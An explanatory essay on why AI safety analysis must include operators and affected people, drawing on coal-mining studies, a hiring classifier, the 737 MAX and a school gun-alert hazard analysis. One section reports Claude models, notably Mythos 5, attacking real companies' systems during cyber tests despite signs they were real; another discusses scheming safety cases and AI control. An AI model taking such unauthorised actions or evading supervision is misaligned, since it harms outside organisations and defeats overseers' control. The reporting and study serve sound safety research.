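# Human-AI sociotechnical systems: why safety and trust analysis must include the people who operate AI and the people it affects

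## What a sociotechnical system is and who is in it

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. In a railway, for example, trains, signals, drivers, timetables and the law on working hours all affect whether passengers arrive unhurt. An artificial intelligence (AI) system in use is also a sociotechnical system. Its best-known part is the model, a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into a score, a prediction or text. The system also includes the people who collected those examples, the organisation that bought the model, the employees who act on its output, and the people whose lives that output changes, who may never have heard of the model. Researchers in safety engineering, philosophy and the study of work have argued that nobody can judge the safety of such a system from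 the model alone. This argument is older than AI, and the term "sociotechnical system" comes from coal mining.

### Coal mines and the origin of the term

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for ways to raise productivity in post-war British industry. Coal was the country's main source of power, but the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Eric Trist, a founding member of the institute, recalled in his history *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

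The new machinery also changed how miners' work was organised. In unmechanised pits, small groups of miners took responsibility for the whole cycle of work and managed themselves. "Longwall" mining used machines along a much longer coal face, gave each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the work. Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on one new seam had gone back to working in largely self-governing groups. They swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Absence was low and accidents were infrequent. Trist and Bamforth published a paper on the longwall method in 1951, but the managers of the regional coal board stopped the research on the new seam and objected to any mention of it.

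Trist therefore proposed studying people and equipment as one "socio-technical" system, in which economic results and workers' job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit each other. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machines seemed to require, while social researchers had treated the workplace as purely social.

The institute later found a good test of the idea. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall panels in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, and each group was paid separately for its one task. On the other panel, 41 men worked as a single team, rotated through the tasks and split their pay equally. The cutters on the conventional panel were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind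 for the next group to dig out. About a quarter of all working time on that panel went on extra work that one group had made for another.

| | Conventional panel | Single-team panel |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

One pair of panels is weak evidence, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. Still, with the same machines, the men in one arrangement lost about twice as many shifts to accidents as the men in the other.

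### What the definitions share and where they differ

The term has since spread to systems engineering, philosophy and the social study of science, and each field uses it differently. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, find that all these uses treat technologies as parts of larger systems that need human or social elements to work. They adopt a philosophical account in which these systems are built from technologies, human agents and institutions. They use "institutions" to mean rules, whether laws or habits, not organisations. For AI they add artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings without a person adjusting them, and technical rules, which govern how those agents interact.

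Definitions differ on who belongs to a sociotechnical system. The mining studies covered miners and their managers, and the later design tradition kept that focus. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, compares eight rules of thumb from that tradition with recent AI guidelines. The older rules mostly concern how people carry out tasks, communicate and share effort. The AI guidelines list fairness separately, and Herrmann links it to people who do not use the system and have only a passive role in it. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a work on risk evaluation, lists human operators, organisational structures, work processes and the external environment, but does not name these people separately. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, counts the "subjects" of a system among its parts. The wider definition seems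 right for AI, because miners worked on coal, whereas AI can be used on people, such as job applicants, who have a large stake in how they are treated.

There is also disagreement about how far a system extends. Fred Emery, a colleague of Trist's, wanted to reserve the term for organisations that depend directly on material means for their output, such as a mine or a mill. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs and political and economic forces, as well as data pipelines and user interfaces. A definition that wide risks excluding nothing. Safety engineering offers a workable limit, also described in the paper, that depends on the question being asked. The analyst first names the outcomes to prevent, then includes as much of the system's development, operation and management as is needed to trace the paths to them.

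Policy documents are often vaguer than any of this. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, complain that some leave the word undefined and that others use it for whatever seems too messy for engineers. (They also explain the spelling: management research tends to keep the hyphen, and the social study of science drops it.)

### A hiring tool, part by part

Hiring makes a convenient example because most readers have been through it. In the conventional process that *Better Together* (2025) describes, an employer advertises a job, recruiters draw up a shortlist with the help of a keyword-based score for each CV, and a hiring manager interviews the shortlisted candidates and decides. Many employers now put a further filter in front of the recruiters. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of one such filter,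 from a company called pymetrics. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The system worked like this:

1. pymetrics built 16 online games to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism.
2. The employer chose at least 50 of its current employees in the role. Their play supplied the examples of suitable people, and random profiles from the pymetrics database supplied the contrast.
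3. From these examples pymetrics trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two groups.
4. Each applicant played 12 or 16 of the games. pymetrics stored the results and used them again if the same person applied for another position on its platform within 330 days.
5. The classifier gave the applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 became "do not recommend", which happened to 41.8% of applications on average.
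6. Staff at the employer saw the recommendation and decided whom to interview. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so they were unlikely to look at anyone the classifier had not recommended.
7. The applicant received a rejection, probably without any person having considered her application.

A *component* is one part of a system that an engineer can test by itself, such as the classifier in this example. The *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Here it records whether a profile belongs to one of the chosen employees or to the random group. But the employer wants to know who would do the job well, and uses resemblance to current staff as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about.

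"Proxy" also means a feature that stands in for a protected trait such as race, as a first name on a CV can. The games contained no names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, yet Bommasani and colleagues found an adverse impact on Black applicants for about one position in ten. Under the US guideline they applied, this means the recommendation rate for Black applicants was less than four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group, by a margin too large to put down to chance.

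A *false positive* is a case that the system flags although nothing is wrong. If "do not recommend" is the flag, a false positive is an applicant who was flagged but would have done the job well. pymetrics coded "recommend" as the positive answer, so the same mistake is a false negative under its coding. Treating the flag as the positive answer is natural for fraud detectors and weapon scanners, which flag trouble. Under either coding, nobody can count these mistakes from the pymetrics records, because Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict good work.

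A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent, such as the rejection of a capable applicant for no good reason. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. One hazard here is that nobody reads the applications below the threshold. This doesn't harm applicants whom the classifier judged correctly, but if it misjudged someone, nobody will catch the mistake.

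### Four roles

The *developer*, here pymetrics, builds the AI component. The *deploying organisation*, here the employer, puts it to use. European law calls these two the "provider" and the "deployer". An *operator* is a person who uses, supervises or acts on the output as part of a job. An *affected person* is someone whose life the output changes, whether or not she uses the system or knows about it.

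Operators work in different roles and organizations. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, notes that recruiting may fall to a human resources department, an outside agency or a manager hiring for their own team. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes Barcelona's public employment agency, where a single analyst is the intermediary between the employer's vacancy and the matching platform.

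People in each of these roles have some power over the system but lack some of the knowledge they need to use it well. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed the research and regulations on AI in hiring. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how they behave at a particular employer. Employers choose and configure the product and are legally responsible for the result, but cannot inspect its inner workings. Applicants can complain or contest a decision, but cannot see the scoring method or filtering criteria. A system may also have several developers, with one vendor supplying the program that reads CVs and another the program that ranks them.

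One person can hold two roles. A hiring manager who picks the 50 employees whose gameplay trains the classifier, and later acts on its recommendations, does part of the developer's work and then becomes an operator. A recruiter who operates the tool and then applies to another pymetrics client must play the games, and so becomes an affected person. Applicants also use the software, but they are not operators, because they do not use it as part of a job and have no authority over what happens next. This distinction matters when a vendor reports that "users" are satisfied, because it may have asked only recruiters.

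### Reliability and safety

A component is *reliable* if it does what its specification says, while a system is *safe* if losses do not occur. People often mistake reliability for safety, and Dobbe argues that much current work on AI safety makes this mistake, including the first *International AI Safety Report*, a January 2025 survey by 96 experts. He grants that the survey mentions approaches that cover the whole system, but it concentrates on technical remedies.

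The pymetrics records show how a hiring system can repeatedly reject the same people even if every classifier in it meets its specification. Of the models, 42 served more than one company, so a rejection at one of those companies guaranteed a rejection at any other that used the same model. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received "do not recommend" for all ten, which is more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions had been independent. When the researchers simulated every applicant applying for every position, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model, though some of the people rejected ten times may have been unsuited to the ten jobs they applied for. Testing a single classifier could not have revealed this pattern of repeated rejection, because it arises from many employers relying on one vendor. Safety engineers call safety an emergent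 property because it likewise depends on how the parts of a system are arranged.

Sharma and Molamohammadi similarly argue that a program that reads CVs may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off. They base this on the literature and do not measure the effect.

Conversely, a mediocre classifier does little damage at an employer whose recruiters have time to read every rejected application carefully, and do. Its errors create hours of work, but capable people still get interviews. Kroll and colleagues do consider good component performance necessary, but not sufficient.

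Chen and Metcalf call sociotechnical analysis a complement to technical analysis. An engineer can establish whether the code works, how often the scores are right on test data and whether the product meets the customer's specification. A sociotechnical analysis also covers what happens once people use the product or are affected by it. Kudina and van de Poel give the example of an algorithm that searches for welfare fraud. Its fairness depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. Measuring the model won't answer these questions, but it is still necessary, because no study of the agency's habits can replace it. Researchers found the racial disparities at pymetrics by calculating selection rates position by position, and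 interviews with recruiters would probably have missed them.

The hiring case leaves open whether any amount of testing on the model could show that its use will not lead to losses, how many of its mistakes an operator would catch and under what conditions, and what harms to affected people an accuracy figure leaves out. Human prejudice can enter through the records a model learns from, the choice of label, or the way people respond to a score, and the remedy depends on the source. The case also raises the question of what could justify trust, which is the willingness to be vulnerable to a party one cannot monitor or control. A recruiter can at least compare a tool's advice with the people she meets, but the applicant sees only the rejection, and it is unclear what could justify the applicant's trust.

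## Why safety cannot be established by testing the model alone

Developers can test a model on millions of examples before anyone relies on it, so one might hope that enough testing would show it to be safe. Engineers once had the same hope for the software that controls aircraft and power plants. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline called system safety, drew seven lessons from what went wrong, and Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied them to AI. His chapter and the work of Kroll and colleagues on past disasters supply most of the following argument:

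1. Losses occur in systems in use.
2. The same component can be safe in one system and unsafe in another.
3. What a system does depends on what its people know, what they may do and how much time they have.
4. What counts as a loss depends partly on the people who bear it.

It follows that an analysis which omits operators and affected people cannot support a claim of safety.

Whether a system is safe depends partly on facts about people, and testing the model alone does not establish those facts. Such a test can still reveal dangers, for example that a drug-dosing program sometimes recommends ten times the right dose. Even an analysis that includes everyone involved may miss something.

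Computer scientists encountered a version of this argument in research on fairness. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" that designers can fall into when they treat an algorithm separately from its social setting. One is assuming that a tool built for one setting will work in another.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, so engineers could state exactly what it would do.

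Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to raise the nose further when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. MCAS was meant to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the software, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked:

1. Two sensors measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.
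2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the reading from either sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to lower the nose.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot had used the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

On both flights the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor's in Indonesia and 59 degrees higher in Ethiopia. During the last minutes of the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered each push until the last few.

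The sensor data were wrong in these crashes, so people are mistaken when they cite them as accidents in which no part of the aircraft was broken. The software, however, may have worked as specified. Dewi Daniels, who directs a software safety firm, wrote in *Correctness by Construction* (2020) that there was no evidence that MCAS failed to meet its requirements. He thought the requirements themselves specified unsafe behaviour, apparently because the engineers had considered only a single activation. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". The two verdicts may concern different documents, since code can match its detailed specification and still violate a broader requirement for the aircraft.

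To test what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the activation, so the pilots faced one clear problem. The crews in the real aircraft also had to deal with a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once, so it classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

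The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had shown the same sensor fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. Those pilots eventually switched off the electric control of the stabiliser, adjusted it by hand and completed the flight. The two flights therefore ended differently despite having the same software and the same fault. This does not prove that the second crew was at fault. The NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. It was concerned with the gap between the assumptions behind the design and the several simultaneous alarms that the crews faced.

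The case also supports the claim that a component can be safe in one system and unsafe in another. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing pointed regulators to the software's successful record in a military tanker, the KC-46. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots. The crashes are less informative about the fourth premise, since everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss.

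### Emergence

Safety is an *emergent* property, like the pattern of repeated rejections in the hiring records. Kroll and colleagues explain emergence as a matter of scale, meaning that an emergent property has a simple description at the level of the whole system and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts. Someone who knew every part and every interaction could in principle work out whether the system is safe, but test results for the individual parts leave out the interactions.

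An accident can therefore happen even when every part does what its designers intended. In her lectures, Leveson has used a clearer example than the 737 MAX, an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. Its software sensibly blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft on the runway, while the aircraft was in the air. But the wheels aquaplaned on landing and the software treated the aircraft as still airborne, so the pilots could not use the reversers when they needed them.

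In his reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe gives examples in which a model's accuracy does not determine whether its use is safe. Accurate facial recognition can do grave harm when used by people who want to persecute a group, and greater accuracy makes the harm worse. Weather models are often wrong, but airlines can use them safely because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A self-driving car can become less safe in a new place even without a malicious user. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described how the company Cruise expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses.

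Engineers should test the combinations too, and Boeing's simulator sessions would have been more useful if they had included the faulty sensor. But a general-purpose model has endless combinations to test. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains, nobody can say that a system fails in one case out of a million without knowing what the million cases are, and nobody can list everything that people will ask of such a model. No finite set of tests can therefore give full assurance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that even a thorough assessment may go out of date, because a company that builds its product on another firm's language model does not control when that firm updates the model.

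This problem also applies to sociotechnical analysis, because including people increases the number of possible situations. Kroll and colleagues accept that nobody can prove safety absolutely and that any safety claim holds only under the assumptions of the analysis. *Epistemic Norms* compares this with clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about drugs far more reliable than they would otherwise be. On this view, model tests and wider studies are both worth doing, although neither guarantees safety.

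### Hazards that travel with the model

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, name two approaches to AI safety. "Downstream" safety means judging a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. "Upstream" safety concerns traits that a large model may carry into any application, such as an ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk do much of their work upstream, and they have a serious objection to the second premise: some models might be dangerous in nearly every system.

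In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct response, argued that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful.

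The best defence of the second premise is that a dangerous capability leads to a loss only if other conditions are also met. A would-be bomb maker must get access to the model, obtain materials and avoid detection, and each step gives someone a chance to intervene. This is a good defence for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but a weaker one for a model that anyone can download and run. The developer then doesn't know the conditions in which each copy is used, and must plan for the worst conditions that are at all likely. In practice, the remaining safety decisions are how to train the model and whether to release it.

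A further difficulty is that a model may have misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those its developers intended. In most of safety engineering, components do not work against the safeguards. A worn valve may fail, but it does not try to evade inspection. A capable model with misaligned goals might, and the people and monitors around it would then be a less independent protection than they appear. Aviation and nuclear power offer few lessons about such components, although they offer some about people who hide bad news.

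Even if a model cannot do something dangerous on its own, the system it is part of might be able to. Google DeepMind built a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, around its model's inability to scheme, which means to covertly pursue goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that the model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that scheming would require. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds this approach understandable but incomplete. When a company uses a model internally, the system that matters for safety also includes whatever the company has connected to the model, and the combination might have capabilities relevant to scheming that the model alone lacks. The reviewers did not have an adequate description of the whole system, so they built one themselves.

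These reviewers, who were examining a catastrophic risk, reached much the same position as Dobbe and Leveson. They also see a use for "AI control", which treats the model as an untrusted component in a larger workflow. The two camps' methods are more similar than their polemics suggest.

They still disagree strongly about what deserves attention. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, or from hypothetical future inventions, particularly where these draw attention away from real systems. Their worry about where money and talent go is reasonable, but it does not show that the risk is small. A model that tries to escape supervision is a hazard in their own sense of the word, and emergence gives no reason to expect only small or familiar losses.

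Critics of the upstream camp have a stronger case when they examine the evidence AI companies offer. Leading developers publish "frontier safety frameworks", which set out what protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that these frameworks cover only the model and its perimeter, and that they amount to security, meaning the enforcement of boundaries a developer has drawn. The paper grants that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real-world risk. Still, a company could follow its framework fully while the system as a whole stays unsafe.

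The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Testing alone may be enough to show that a model is too dangerous to be safe in almost any realistic setting. But a good test result cannot establish that a model is safe, because safety also depends on what people connect the model to and what they do with it.

### Where the system ends

If safety depends on managers, regulators and competitors as well as on pilots, an analyst could keep adding causes indefinitely. Kroll and colleagues concede that the boundary of a system is "resistant to firm definition". Starting from specified losses helps, but the chain of causes behind a loss can still be long.

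In a 2022 chapter, Dobbe recommends that a safety analysis include the conditions of an accident over which the designers have some control. He applies this rule to software that predicts where crimes will occur. A developer might correct the program's output until it passes a test for bias. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests may become the data for the next version. The designers can find out where their data come from and how the police use the predictions, so the analysis should include both.

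This rule is weak because control is partly a choice. A vendor that never follows up on how customers use its product has less control over the outcome, so the rule would seem to give it less responsibility. Dobbe assigns the remaining conditions to institutions, including regulators, which is sensible but moves the boundary outwards again.

Adding safeguards does not always help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they make a complex system more complex and can cause new accidents. Leveson answers that a safeguard helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system, but that redesigning the system to remove the hazard is even better. Kroll and colleagues adopt this view.

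General-purpose AI doesn't even have a settled list of uses to start from. In his reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models. The first claim seems too strong, though his argument does show that nobody can certify such a model for all its uses at once. A hospital could still assess one use with its own staff and patients, provided it can prevent or detect other uses.

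### People as a source of uncertainty

Another reason for engineers to leave people out is that people are hard to predict. A component has a specification, whereas an operator may be tired, new to the job, or using a shortcut that works better than the manual. Dobbe notes that such departures from procedure are common in every system and often happen for good reasons.

*The Missing Variable* tries to bring people into the arithmetic. Risk analysts traditionally describe a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. The paper multiplies the list by a new term, STA, for "socio-technical alignment":

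R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

Here *s* is the scenario. STA lies between 0 and 2. A value below 1 means the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together well, which reduces the risk, and a value above 1 means they fit badly, which increases it. The paper applies the formula to a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI component warns operators when escaping gas is about to reach a flammable concentration. The comparison is qualitative, however, and nobody has shown how to measure STA, so a single number for training, trust and safety culture together is falsely precise.

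Leveson's approach requires less, because the designer does not have to estimate how often operators will make mistakes. Dobbe describes it as a move from probabilities to constraints, in which the designer tries to ensure that operators can notice a mistake and reverse it in time. An organisation can also check its assumptions about people. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a crew might face at the same time, and that regulators develop validated tools for testing how pilots respond. It also noted that in 2002 a joint study by regulators and industry had found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification still did not require them.

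Airline pilots are easier to generalise about than chatbot users because they hold licences, follow written procedures and train in simulators. Chatbot users may have no training and no common task, so results from one group may not apply to another. This limits what a sociotechnical analysis can establish. But if people vary a great deal and the outcome depends on them, a test that leaves them out is even less informative. Evidence is mixed on the separate question of how effectively trained operators can supervise a machine.

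### Who decides what counts as a loss

Cummings defined safety at the National Academies workshop as freedom from risk, and added that in practice it is a social construct, a level of risk people have agreed to accept. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society observed that people do not share risk equally, and that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it.

Kroll and colleagues recall, for example, that the US car industry used to promote the slogan "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement", where "engineering" referred to the roads. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to losses that this slogan left out, including injuries to pedestrians and the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of their own car. New measurements of engines or brakes would not have identified these as losses to consider.

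The argument depends only on a modest reading of the fourth premise. Affected people know of losses that designers overlook, so an analyst who never asks them will have an incomplete list. A more ambitious reading adds that affected people have a right to help decide which losses go on the list, but this is harder to defend.

Even the modest reading is open to the complaint that "safety" now covers everything. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow a term from psychology for the way words such as "bullying" and "trauma" have come to include more and milder cases. They start from a common industry definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that the word has since expanded to cover new kinds of harm and less severe ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing.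 The new kinds include both systemic injustice and existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or its prospects, so sociotechnical critics and researchers of catastrophic risk have both broadened the word's meaning.

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether this wider usage is progress, but they suggest it arose because AI can cause harms that older machines could not, and at a larger scale. Their baseline also involves value judgements, since somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. A defender of the wider usage can add that the word matters little as long as the analyst names the losses. For example, an analyst can examine the claim "This system will not wrongly reject capable applicants" whether or not it is called a safety claim.

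This reply works for an analyst, but less well for a regulator. An agency with a legal duty to ensure safety needs to know where that duty ends, and two products that are each "safe" against a different list of losses are hard to compare. Someone must also choose between lists when people's interests conflict, as when an employer fears a bad hire and an applicant fears an unfair rejection.

The objection also threatens the case for including affected people more than the case for including operators. Even under the narrow definition, the first three premises show that an analysis of safety must include operators, because pilots' reactions affect whether passengers die. But that definition excludes the rejected job applicant, who has suffered an injustice but no injury. Including her requires an argument that wrongful rejection counts as a loss, which emergence alone does not show.

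### When Claude models entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills, in environments that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic attaches to its released products.

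Anthropic had already described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At that stage it considered them closer to operational failures. People had left a connection open, and the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. This seemed to clearly support the sociotechnical view.

By September Anthropic had revised the diagnosis and found two faults in the models' own conduct. They had tended to discount evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Another stopped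 as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but carried on in most re-runs. Claude Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most, continued when researchers made the evidence clearer and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The choice of model also mattered. In a simulated recreation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that these rates may not carry over to real situations. It was also assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

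For researchers of catastrophic risk, the case is evidence that models can already behave dangerously in ways that a good account of the surrounding organisation would not have predicted. It makes Kroll and colleagues' dismissal of risk "from AI" hard to maintain. But it also gives their critics little reason to rely on model testing. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. The organisations whose systems the models entered were clearly affected parties, since they had no part in the tests.

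The incidents also make the first premise less clear-cut. These losses occurred in tests, before anyone had deployed the models in the usual sense. A test with access to the outside world is itself a system in use, with operators who make mistakes and people whom those mistakes may harm.

Better isolation would not prevent every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August. Mythos 5 had again taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

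## A worked hazard analysis: the school gun alert that was cancelled and still brought armed police

An engineer who accepts that safety depends on people as well as machines still needs a way to examine both together. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, teach one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
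2. Draw the *control structure*, a map of who or what can direct whom in the system, and what information flows back.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, meaning the instructions and decisions that could create a hazard.
4. Find the scenarios that would lead someone to take those actions.

Older methods of hazard analysis date from the 1940s and treat an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems* that these methods worked poorly for software. A program can contribute to an accident without breaking, as happened with the thrust reversers at Warsaw. An analyst using STPA therefore looks for inadequate control, asking who could have kept the system safe and why they gave the wrong instruction or none at all. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, including a Dutch model for predicting sepsis in premature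 babies, and found that it needed only a few adaptations.

An incident at an American high school is a good exercise in hazard analysis because people noticed the software's mistake within two minutes and the harm happened anyway.

### What happened at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting with friends after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for objects that look like guns. When the software flags something, employees of the vendor, also called Omnilert, look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The school district's safety department then validates or cancels the alert, and calls the police only about validated alerts. Principals and some other staff receive copies of alerts and cancellations,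 but only "for awareness purposes".

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issues an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 pm:** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours are over, the officer calls the local precinct.
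- **7:23 pm:** The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, that several officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the Doritos bag.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of its report, five people in the school district and ten in the police department had received the alert. The principal had opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds.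 The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before it switched the system on, but it had no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this.

Four students, including Allen, sued the vendor, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Some details of that evening come only from their complaint and were still allegations in late November.

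### Applying the four steps

Rismani and colleagues define a loss in STPA as any outcome that violates or disregards something a stakeholder values, so losses are not limited to injuries. *E-LENS* (2025), which covers checking AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness as an example. As in Dobbe's rule, the system's boundary depends on what the designers or managers can control. In an example from Rismani and colleagues, a company repairing a roof can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's house.

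The boundary is awkward for a school district because the district does not command the police. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, a local television report, the inspector general warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved. The district and the police would therefore learn more from a joint analysis than from separate ones.

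For the second step, engineers usually draw boxes joined by arrows. As VTT, a Finnish research institute, describes the convention, those with the most power of command go near the top, and downward arrows stand for their commands. Feedback travels back up. The main controllers at Kenwood fit in a table:

| Controller | What they can do | What they go by |
|---|---|---|
| School district leaders | Buy the system, write the protocol, arrange training | Reviews of past incidents |
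| Omnilert's reviewers | Forward a flagged image or drop it | The image |
| District safety staff | Validate or cancel an alert, call the police | The image, a short video, the camera's location |
| Principal | On paper, contact the safety staff; in practice, also call the resource officer | Text messages with a link to the video |
| School resource officer | Call the precinct | The principal's report |
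| Precinct | Send officers | The resource officer's report |
| Officers at the scene | Stop, handcuff, search or release people | The precinct's description and what they see |

An analyst who worked only from the written protocol would leave out the link from the principal to the resource officer, which is how the false alarm reached the police. The district seems to have been unsure whether that link was part of the protocol. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, and later said that administrators should work directly with the central security staff.

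In the third step, the analyst goes through each controller's possible actions. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways an action can be hazardous: a controller may fail to give a command needed for safety, give an unsafe one, give one too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue too long. Rismani and colleagues want the analyst to state who acts, what they do, which kind of error it is, the circumstances, and the hazard that follows. For Kenwood, one such statement would be: "The principal reports an armed person after safety staff have cancelled the alert, so the police believe that an unarmed student has a gun."

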